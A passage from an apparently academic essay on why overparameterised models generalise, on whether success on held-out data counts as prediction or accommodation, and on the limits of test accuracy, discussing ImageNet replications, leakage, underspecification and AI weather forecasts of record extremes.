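Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the preference for simple functions, without endorsing any of them. One is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has proposed, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that such a broad claim does little to explain the success. Even if the laws of physics are simple, much more argument is needed to show that a small-norm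 function of pixel values will separate cats from dogs.

Another possibility is that scientists simplify the data when they select, standardise and label them. This may explain part of models' success on curated image collections. It applies less well to language models, whose builders use huge amounts of internet text with much less preparation. Researchers could test the idea by varying how carefully they prepare a data set and measuring how test error changes.

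The remaining approach is to look for assumptions that hold in particular fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that real images have distinctive statistical properties, including correlations that follow power laws, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting them. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this something of a retreat, because it gives up the generality of the classical theory and the useful bias may not be towards simplicity. But it is the most promising of the three approaches, because researchers can check its claims about data. It also fits Norton's view of simplicity.

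Researchers disagree about how local the assumptions have to be. Wilson cites work by Micah Goldblum and colleagues suggesting that neural networks are biased towards short descriptions, that real-world data tend to have them, and that even networks designed for images have a bias that helps them learn from tables of data. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is close to ideal for images but unsuitable for some other tasks, including learning from tables.

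### What would settle the matter

For linear regression, researchers have proved which properties of the features make the smallest-norm fit accurate. A comparable theorem for deep networks would have to show that some property of the trained network, together with some condition on the data, keeps the true risk close to the noise level even when the network fits noisy labels exactly. Researchers would also need to be able to check both the property and the condition without first seeing how well the network performs.

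Researchers do not yet agree on why some models that fit their training data perfectly also generalise well. Belkin and colleagues emphasise the training method, which in linear regression leads to the solution with the smallest norm. Wilson emphasises the network's structure, citing experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fitted its training data. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, so gradient descent can't be the whole explanation.

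Experimenters could test a candidate theorem by building pairs of data sets, one that meets its condition and one that does not, and training networks to fit both exactly. If only the networks trained on the first kind did well on new cases, that would be strong evidence for the explanation. If the same condition then worked for images, text and tables, Wilson's general preference for simplicity would have the support it now lacks. If each field needed a different condition, an exact fit would be harmless only where scientists had specific knowledge about their data.

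## Does success on held-out data count as prediction?

When several models fit the training data exactly, that fit does not show which will do well on new cases, so researchers test the models on held-out data and call the outputs predictions. Philosophers of science usually mean something narrower by "prediction". They contrast it with accommodation, in which a theory agrees with evidence that its author built it to fit, and they have long disagreed about whether evidence supports a theory more when it was predicted rather than accommodated.

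The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes suggested that prediction seems special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it. Those grounds make the hypothesis better supported, and a guess without them gains no support from being made first.

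### Two definitions of novel evidence

On the temporal definition, versions of which Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos held, evidence is novel if nobody knew it when the theorist constructed the theory. This means the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was not novel evidence for general relativity, because astronomers had known about it for decades, yet physicists still regard it as strong support for the theory. On the use-based definition, evidence is novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, regardless of when the evidence was discovered. The Mercury anomaly meets this definition if, as many philosophers believe, Einstein did not use it to construct his theory.

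Roger White gave a standard formulation of the use-based definition in 2003. A theory T accommodates a datum D if T entails D, D is true, and someone constructed T to entail D. T predicts D if the first two conditions hold but nobody constructed T to entail D. Held-out data seem to be novel in this sense by design.

Some philosophers have claimed that evidence gives no support to a theory built to accommodate it, because the theory was bound to fit. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students, and proposes the result as the class average. This method would have produced a hypothesis that fitted the scores whatever they were, but the hypothesis could not have fitted them if it were false.

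Most defenders of prediction now make the weaker claim that predictive success is a sign of some other merit. Patrick Maher imagined a forecaster who predicts 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. A spectator who has watched those 99 tosses lists their results and guesses the last one. We would trust the forecaster far more, because the chance of 99 lucky guesses is less than 1 in 10²⁹, so the forecaster presumably has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. In that case, it hardly matters who predicted them in advance, because anyone can see the pattern.

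### Prediction as a sign that nobody overfitted

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggested that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If we don't know their theories or methods, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

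Suppose Penny has only the first four of the five readings and has to predict the fifth, at x = 4, which turns out to be 4.1. A cubic through her four points gives 0.0, while a least-squares line gives 3.85. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, then over many repetitions the line would come within 0.5 of the new reading 71% of the time, and the cubic 16%. A prediction that close therefore raises the odds that Penny fitted a line rather than a cubic by a factor of about 4.5.

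If we know that both fitted straight lines, Annie has the advantage. Her line uses five readings instead of four, so its variance at x = 5 is 1.1σ², compared with 2.7σ² for Penny's. On this account, prediction matters only when we don't know how someone arrived at a theory. If we can calculate the Akaike scores of both theories, who predicted what doesn't matter.

Wang-Yen Lee analysed the argument as two inequalities between likelihoods and saw no good reason to accept the second. The example shows that such inequalities depend on details such as where the prediction is made. If Penny had predicted a reading at x = 1.5, between her known inputs, the line would have succeeded 86% of the time and the cubic 81%, so her success would have been almost no evidence about which method she used. Large networks weaken the inference further, because some of them predict held-out data well despite having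 fitted the noise.

In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) think prediction has some value even when Akaike scores are available. The Akaike criterion cannot be used to confirm its own assumptions or to decide which families of models deserve consideration, and a successful prediction gives some independent assurance about both. But they also think that predicting the continuation of an established pattern, such as that a desk measured today will be the same length tomorrow, carries negligible weight.

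### Why accommodated data may be more trustworthy

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodated data are less likely than predicted data to be fraudulent. Scientists who have made a prediction have a motive to distort the results to fit it, whereas people who collect data before anyone has formulated the hypothesis can't skew the data towards it. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön invented semiconductor data that agreed with accepted theories, and his fraud came to light in 2002 because several data sets contained identical noise. Scientists can also deceive themselves. After René Blondlot announced in 1903 that he had discovered N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist, over 40 French scientists reported seeing their effects.

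To show that this affects the hypothesis as well as the data, Dellsén uses a rule for updating on uncertain evidence, Jeffrey conditionalisation:

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D)

Suppose the hypothesis H has a probability of 0.8 if the reported data D are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. If we are 98% sure that accommodated data are accurate and 90% sure that predicted data are, H has a probability of 0.79 with accommodation and 0.75 with prediction. The argument assumes that everything else is equal, and Dellsén accepts that prediction may have other advantages in the same case. The difference in trust in the data will also be smaller if scientists favour a type of theory from the start, because they could then drop awkward readings to help it fit.

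Held-out data can have both advantages. In Pizzochero and Ratti's experiment, the pathologists who labelled the lymph node patches were not trying to confirm the network's answers, and the researchers did not train the network on the held-out patches.

### Selection on patterns

Pizzochero and Ratti nevertheless argue that most successful outputs of machine learning models are closer to accommodation than to prediction. They start from the definitions given by White, who compared theorising to selecting a theory from a library shelf. They think this describes training well, since the design of a network determines which functions are on the shelf and training selects one. A correct output y for an input x is an accommodation if training selected the model to give y for x, and otherwise a prediction.

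Taken literally, this makes every correct answer on an unseen case a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti reject that reading. They argue that training selects a model on patterns, not on single inputs. They use "patterns" in the sense of Dennett's real patterns, which are regularities that allow a shorter description of the data. A correct answer is an accommodation to the extent that the input contains patterns on which the model was selected.

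In their experiment, the network started from random parameters, so it could learn about tissue only from the first hospital's patches. Some patterns in those patches distinguish cancerous from healthy tissue, while others came from the way the hospital prepared and stained its slides. Ideally, a held-out patch from the same hospital contains only these kinds of patterns. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore regard correct answers on such patches as pure accommodation, despite the AUC of 0.98.

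Patches from the second hospital, where the AUC was 0.94, show the same cancer patterns as the training data but are stained differently. Correct answers on them are partly accommodation and partly prediction. A pure prediction would require an input that shared no patterns with the training data, and a correct answer on such an input would be luck.

### The prediction score

Nobody can list the patterns in an image, so Pizzochero and Ratti use the network's own representation as a substitute. Before its final step, the network turns each patch x into 512 numbers, which they rescale to form a vector z(x) of length 1. They find the k training patches whose vectors are closest to z(x) and calculate

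S = (average distance from z(x) to those k vectors) / √2

A score of 0 with k = 1 means the patch coincides with a training patch in this representation. A score of 1 means its vector is at right angles to every training patch's vector.

With 10 neighbours, correctly classified patches from the second hospital had a median score of 0.11, and nine in ten scored below 0.21. Wrongly classified patches had a median score of 0.19. For correctly classified patches, the network's confidence was close to 1 up to a score of about 0.15 and then fell steadily. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that the outputs most like predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

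They then tested ESM-2, a model from Meta with 650 million parameters that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Its training data date from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins from database entries created in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and examined the 5,583 hidden amino acids that the model predicted correctly. Because the training set was too large to process, they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older sequences. The nearest neighbours in the full set would be at least as close.

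| Correct outputs | Median score, 1 neighbour | Median score, 1,000 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patches, first hospital | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Patches, second hospital | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Proteins entered in 2026 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

### Can the score measure shared patterns?

The median scores in the first two rows of the table are almost identical, which is a problem if the score measures shared patterns. On Pizzochero and Ratti's account, held-out patches from the first hospital share all their patterns with the training data, while patches from the second share only some, so their scores should differ. Pizzochero and Ratti take the similarity as further evidence that the answers on the second hospital's patches are mostly accommodation.

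Another explanation is that the network may have discarded the difference in staining, because training rewards it for keeping only what helps to separate cancerous from healthy tissue. Patches that look quite different to a pathologist would then be close together in the representation. In that case, a short distance would show that the network treats two patches alike, but not that they contain the same patterns.

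The scale is also arbitrary. With one neighbour, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 − S². Someone who measured distance as one minus the cosine would report 0.012 instead of 0.11, and 0.036 instead of 0.19. The scores would stay in the same order, but whether a score looks low depends on the formula. Pizzochero and Ratti say that readers should use the score only for comparisons. That is sensible, but comparisons alone cannot establish that accommodation is the larger part of any output.

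The link between high scores and low confidence results partly from how the network separates the classes. The training patches form two dense arcs in the representation, one for each class, and the network's final step divides the space between them. A patch that falls in the gap is far from both arcs and close to the dividing line, so the network will classify it with low confidence even if that kind of tissue appears in the training data.

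The protein test has further limits. Each protein has a single representation, so all its hidden amino acids receive the same score, however easy or hard they are to guess. Pizzochero and Ratti give scores only for correct outputs, so the test cannot show whether errors occur farther from the training data. Scores for randomly shuffled sequences would help show whether a median of 0.17 is close.

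### General relativity and other inductive successes

Under the criterion, nearly every successful induction seems to count as accommodation. When Clairaut forecast the return of Halley's comet, he relied on the comet obeying the same law as the planets. If its motion had shared no pattern with theirs, his success would have been luck. By the same reasoning, he only accommodated the comet's return rather than predicted it.

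Pizzochero and Ratti discuss this objection in the case of general relativity, which predicted that the sun would bend starlight. They reply that scientists select a theory partly by its fit to data and partly by principles that do not come from those data. Einstein relied on the equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and on general covariance, which says that the laws of physics take the same form in all coordinates. Even on their account, the implications of these principles for starlight are prediction-like. They regard the constraints on machine learning models, by contrast, as unrelated to any particular subject.

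This reply points to a real difference, because a theory based on a principle can apply to cases unlike any on record. But the equivalence principle rests partly on observations that bodies of different materials fall at the same rate, so patterns in older data support general relativity too. The reply is also less convincing for laws that scientists found mainly by fitting data. It implies that Uranus's agreement with Kepler's law was an accommodation, although Kepler had never heard of the planet.

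Some of the constraints on Pizzochero and Ratti's network also came from outside the data. During training they randomly flipped the patches and varied their brightness and colour, as is common. These changes build in the assumption that a tumour is still a tumour whatever the orientation of the tissue or the shade of the stain. That assumption was not learned from the first hospital's patches, and staining is what differs between the two hospitals. By the standard they apply to general relativity, part of the network's success at the second hospital is therefore prediction-like. Retraining it without the changes in colour would show how large that part is.

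### What a held-out case tests

Success on held-out cases from the same source differs from fitting the training data, so calling it "pure accommodation" is also misleading. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels about as well as true ones, and only accuracy on held-out images distinguished the networks that had learned something general. The networks trained on true labels could have failed that test, so passing it is evidence in the sense that Roberts and Pashler required.

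Huegerich (2025), in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, defends held-out success on similar grounds. In his example, a pupil repeatedly weighs a dumbbell on a scale that reads up to 10 pounds in tenths of a pound, and gets 3.0 each time. Countless curves pass through her first eight readings, but only about one in a hundred also passes through the ninth. A curve that someone draws after seeing all nine has not passed this test. Huegerich therefore evaluates whole procedures for getting from data to predictions, and excludes any that nobody could plausibly have chosen without knowing the answers.

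Maher's argument about the coin tosses also applies here. Thousands of correct answers on held-out cases are good evidence that a network's training produced a reliable method for cases of that kind. Huegerich also limits his justification to a class of similar tasks. His account leaves open whether patches from another hospital belong to that class.

Pizzochero and Ratti have a stronger case that success within one hospital does not show which features a network uses. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining could do just as well on its held-out patches as one that relied on signs of cancer. Correct answers at the second hospital are better evidence that the network uses features of the disease. For this reason, Pizzochero and Ratti hold that success under changed conditions can strongly confirm a model, even if most of that success is accommodation. They also allow that a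 model can be novel in other ways, by connecting inputs to outputs where no theory did, by rivalling an existing theory, or by being more accurate.

Pizzochero and Ratti are less persuasive about scientific realism. Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues have argued that a model's record of novel predictions would be a miracle unless the model had captured something about its target. Pizzochero and Ratti object that accommodated success is no miracle, because the selection of the model explains it. Selection explains why the network fits the first hospital's patches, but to explain its success at the second hospital, we also have to suppose that the patterns it found are present there.

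### What counts as prediction on each account

The idea that prediction comes in degrees is older than this debate about machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mario Alai proposed in 2014 that evidence is novel if the theorist did not need it to construct the theory, it was improbable beforehand, and it differs in kind from the data the theorist used. Evidence can meet the last two conditions to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies the main accounts to correct answers in the tissue experiment.

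| Account | What makes a success a prediction | Held-out patches, first hospital | Patches, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Nobody knew the evidence when the theorist built the model | No, because pathologists had already labelled them | No, for the same reason |
| Use-based, as in White, Hitchcock and Sober and Dellsén | Nobody built the model to fit the evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Alai | The evidence was not needed, was improbable, and differs in kind from the data used | Only slightly | Somewhat more |
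| Pizzochero and Ratti | The input contains patterns on which training did not select the model | No | Partly |

Held-out data test whether a model does more than repeat what its builders gave it, and White's definition fits that test best. The graded accounts are better at showing how far a success extends. To score highly on either, the tissue network would have to be right often enough to rule out luck on patches that differ from its training data in several ways at once, such as tissue from another organ photographed with another scanner.

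## Does test accuracy carry over to new conditions?

The tissue network did almost as well at the second hospital as at the first, but its builders could not have predicted this from the first hospital's slides. A test score reliably predicts performance on future cases only if the test cases played no part in building the model and the future cases come from the same source. Researchers have measured what happens when these conditions fail slightly or badly.

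### A second ImageNet test

For almost ten years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images, and they often adjusted a model until its score on those images improved. The scores might therefore have depended heavily on those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a second test set of 10,000 images. They collected photographs from Flickr, the same website as the originals, uploaded at about the same time. Paid online workers then picked the pictures that showed each object, following instructions close to those used for the first set.

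Every model did worse on the new images, but the order of the models barely changed.

| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, new images | Rank, original | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

These losses are too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most one percentage point. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning to the old images were to blame. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and to 1.7 in a similar experiment with CIFAR-10. However, Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning caused a similar loss in every model.

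They thought it more likely that the new images were harder. To test this, they assembled three versions of the new test set, which differed in how many of the workers had picked each image. Every image in the three versions had a correct label.

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
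| 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy differed by about 14 points depending on which of these versions was used, roughly the gap between the best network in the study and the worst one developed after AlexNet. Accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on a detail of image selection that few users of the test would think to ask about.

Even the version meant to match the original was harder than intended. About ten workers judged each image, so the share who picked it depended partly on chance. If most candidate images are unclear, an image picked by 70% of a small group is more likely to be an unclear one whose share came out too high than a clear one whose share came out too low. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the shares again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

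Recht and colleagues also offered a simple model of why the ranking survived. Suppose each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier with skill s has an accuracy of

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising μ lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by the same amount for every classifier, so no two of them change places. The four models in the table fit this quite well, with drops in Φ⁻¹(accuracy) of between 0.31 and 0.36. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation. But it makes clear how much the stable ranking could owe to the same images being hard for every model.

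### How far rankings carry over

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers model rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, because rankings replicate and accuracy figures do not. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* with a data set the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. It has 1,000 deliberately unrelated classes, none of them in ImageNet, and software assigned the labels from web captions without human checking. They trained nine network designs on it from scratch. The designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. Because every network was trained on the new data, the result applies to designs and does not show that a network already trained on ImageNet would keep its rank on unfamiliar images.

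Other evidence is less favourable. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) used images collected for practical purposes, rather than gathered from the web for a benchmark. On most of these data sets, a gain of ten points on ImageNet went with a gain of less than half a point. The exceptions were photographs from wildlife cameras, with a gain of 1.1 points, and microscope images of proteins, with 2.9. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 network designs on several data sets. For many of them, ImageNet was a decent guide to the best design, but on three, some of the best ImageNet designs did very badly. A design that ranks high on ImageNet is therefore worth trying first, but it still needs to be tested on the new data.

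Rankings of language models are even less reliable. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that developers train these models on much of the internet, so a weaker model may win because its training data resembles the test. He suggests giving every model the same practice material before comparing them. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank, and model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then someone adds two weak models, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

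### Leakage

A test score can also be too high because the model was built using information about the answers that will not be available for new cases. This is called leakage. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 1,000 yes-or-no measurements that have nothing to do with the illness. By luck, the best of these measurements will agree with the diagnosis in about 66 patients. If the researcher picks it using all 100 patients and only then sets 20 aside as a test, it will be right for about 66% of those 20 on average, but for only half of new patients.

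In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews of leakage errors from across the sciences and sorted the errors into three groups.

- The training and test data are not properly separate. The researcher may select variables or fill in missing values using both, or the same case may appear in both.
- The model uses an input it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure using the fact that a patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure.
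- The test cases do not represent the cases that the scientific claim is about. A study of whether tissue images reveal gene mutations in new patients tested its model on further images of the patients it had trained on.

Many statisticians would not call the last group leakage, because it can occur without the model seeing any test answers. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also leads researchers to overestimate how well the model will perform.

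Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its most recent update, in May 2024. In a review of attempts to predict legal decisions, 156 of 171 papers had errors of this kind. They regard their total as a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The list can't show what share of all machine learning papers are affected, because people tend to review fields where they already suspect a problem.

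Kapoor and Narayanan themselves reanalysed research on predicting civil war. Political scientists had reported that complex methods such as random forests far outperformed logistic regression, which is decades older. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers and found leakage in all four that reported this advantage. In one, Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so a filled-in value in one set could carry information from the other. Two more papers reused a data set with values filled in this way. In the fourth, Kaufman and colleagues had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex methods were not substantially better than logistic regression.

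This weakens any general claim that Breiman's preferred methods have the lowest held-out error, and it shows that held-out error is easy to measure wrongly. It does not undermine his view that analysts should judge models by it. None of the four errors was visible from reading the papers. Leakage also occurs in prominent work. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it.

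### Equal scores, different models

Even if the test is clean and the score is accurate, two models with the same score may behave differently under new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They then gave all 50 copies a set of stress tests, which use inputs altered in some relevant way.

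| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet, familiar objects in varied settings and positions | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' scores varied 24 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones, and a network's standard score barely predicted its score on the altered images. Still, pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points, so the choice of seed accounts for little of the drop. The result does not conflict with the stable rankings that Recht and colleagues found. Their models differed by tens of points on the original test, whereas these 50 networks were almost tied, so there was almost no initial ranking that could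 carry over.

Arbitrary choices mattered more in some other cases. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's judgements correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They also compared 1,000 linear formulas for predicting eye pressure from genetic variants. Each formula used different members of the same groups of closely correlated variants. The formulas did about equally well on British participants, and their ranking there was only weakly correlated with their ranking on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135).

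Philosophers say that data underdetermine theory when rival theories agree with all the evidence. D'Amour and colleagues' term, underspecification, describes a practical version of this, in which the training data and the test together leave many models tied. Their clearest example is a standard model of an epidemic and involves no neural network. If I of N people are infected and S have not yet caught the disease, then

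dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on, S is close to N, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal only this difference. The share of people infected at the peak depends instead on the product βD, and equals 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start.

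| β per day | D in days | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 15% |

Both versions match the early counts equally well, and would also match any counts held back from the same weeks. But in a city of a million people, one version predicts about 15,000 infected at the peak and the other about 153,000. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other kinds of evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious. The underdetermination therefore lasts only as long as researchers rely on one kind of data.

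In another kind of failure, the wrong model has the best score. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so a model that did not use them would have scored worse at that clinic, and retraining with other seeds would not help. In underspecified problems, by contrast, a model that relies on the right features can score as well as any other, but it is hard to select. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) tries to select such a model for prostate cancer by building in what clinicians have learned from experience.

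### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather can test forecasting models in conditions more extreme than any in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a leading physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES uses physical equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The AI models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a quarter-degree grid.

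Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in each land grid cell outside Antarctica. Values from 2020 broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can break records in many cells at once, so there were far fewer separate events.

Over 2020 as a whole, all three AI models forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made), and all but Pangu-Weather also forecast temperature more accurately at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was greatest for forecasts up to a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days.

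The AI models forecast record heat as too cool, record cold as too warm and record winds as too weak. They also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. A model that could never go beyond the old record would show the same pattern, because if the weather broke the record by four degrees, its forecast would be off by at least four. Zhang and colleagues describe the models as having a soft cap of this kind. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error for cold records hardly changed with the margin.

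Some of this gap would appear even if the AI models had no difficulty extrapolating. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the outcomes possible given its inputs. If an evaluator then selects cases where the outcome was extreme, that average will fall short, and the shortfall will grow with the extremity of the outcome. Selecting cases by outcome also favours a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both models had forecast a record, and HRES again did better. The timing of HRES's advantage also suggests that averaging does not explain the whole gap. The AI models were furthest behind in forecasts a day or two ahead, when the range of possible outcomes is narrowest and averaging should do the least harm.

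The pattern was the same in 2018. It also held when Zhang and colleagues compared operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, judging all of them against the same weather data. But weather that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary in another. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because it had been trained on similar storms elsewhere. A broken local record is therefore an imperfect sign that the weather is outside the range of a model's training data.

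### Probabilistic models and tropical cyclones

Newer AI weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. They compared the models with IFS-ENS, a set of physics-based forecasts from the same European centre. For each storm, they scored how much probability the forecasts gave to the places where the storm went. The table leaves out storms that appeared in too few of the forecasts.

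| AI model | Seasons | Storms scored | Share of storms on which it beat IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

FGN and GenCast also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than IFS-ENS. But both forecast peak winds that were too weak at short and medium lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% on average. This may be partly because ERA5, which they were trained on, understates the peak winds of cyclones. Although researchers had further trained both models on better data, the storms they forecast were still close in strength to those in ERA5.

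This shows that AI models can do well in some rare weather as well as on ordinary days, but it does not overturn the result about records. Cyclones of this strength occur every year, so the training data contain many of them, and Chalumeau and colleagues did not test the models on record-breaking heat or cold. Zhang and colleagues reasonably expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same history, but neither group tested this. The evidence on cyclone tracks is also mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark in which an American physics-based system beat the AI systems tested.

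### When the source itself changes

In a warming climate, the temperatures of 2020 come from a slightly different distribution than those of 1979 to 2017. No random split of the older data could have shown how well a model would perform after the change. Akaike's criterion has the same limitation, since it also assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the old. Ecologists often want to forecast the future of complex systems, but Remington Moll, Daniel Steel and Robert Montgomery argued in 2016 that the assumption is unlikely to hold for such forecasts. Their case study was the return of wolves to Yellowstone National Park.

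The two models of one mean illustrate the danger. With 25 observations and a mean of 0.1, the false model, which fixes the mean at zero, predicted slightly better than the true one. Suppose the mean then changes. The table gives the expected squared errors on new cases.

| Mean of the new cases | Mean estimated from the old cases | Mean set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no change) | 1.04 | 1.01 |
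| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| −0.1 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

If the mean rises to 0.5, the estimate is still centred on 0.1, so bias adds 0.16 to its expected squared error and 0.25 to that of the fixed zero. The ranking reverses, although the analyst made no mistake in the original comparison. If the mean falls to −0.1, the false model's lead grows. The analyst cannot tell from the old data which will happen. Rankings survived on the new ImageNet images because the change hurt every model about equally, whereas a change in the mean, like the change in the weather records, affects some candidates more than others.

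### Physics-based models outside their range

Physics-based models also fail outside the conditions in which people have tested them. Hooke's law fails for an overstretched spring. The two versions of the epidemic use the same equations, but their peaks differ by a factor of ten because early data do not determine the parameters. Physics-based models of the atmosphere also approximate some processes, and HRES had some bias on heat and wind records.

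The reply is right that having equations doesn't guarantee accuracy in new conditions. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of weather model beyond the record, they found the models built on equations more reliable. This was to be expected, because the evidence for the equations of moving air comes from laboratories, other seasons and other climates, and none of it suggests that they stop working one degree above the highest temperature on record in a particular valley. The evidence for a relation that a network has found by fitting past weather is mostly that same weather, though whether the network has in effect learned the physics is a separate question. Scientists therefore need to check which relations and parameter values in either kind of model have support in the new conditions.

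### Evidence for a claim to generalise

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow an approach from psychological testing, where researchers must justify the step from a test score to a claim about a person's ability. They argue that a score supports a claim only if further conditions are met, and that broader claims require more conditions.

| Claim | What has to hold |
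|---|---|
| The model will have about this error on new cases from the same source | The test cases are independent of the model, are independent draws from one source, and are numerous enough |
| It will do about as well on other data sets | Its performance is similar across the relevant data sets and problems, and its score on one measure is informative about others |
| It is this good at the task in general | The problem, the cases and the measure represent the task properly |

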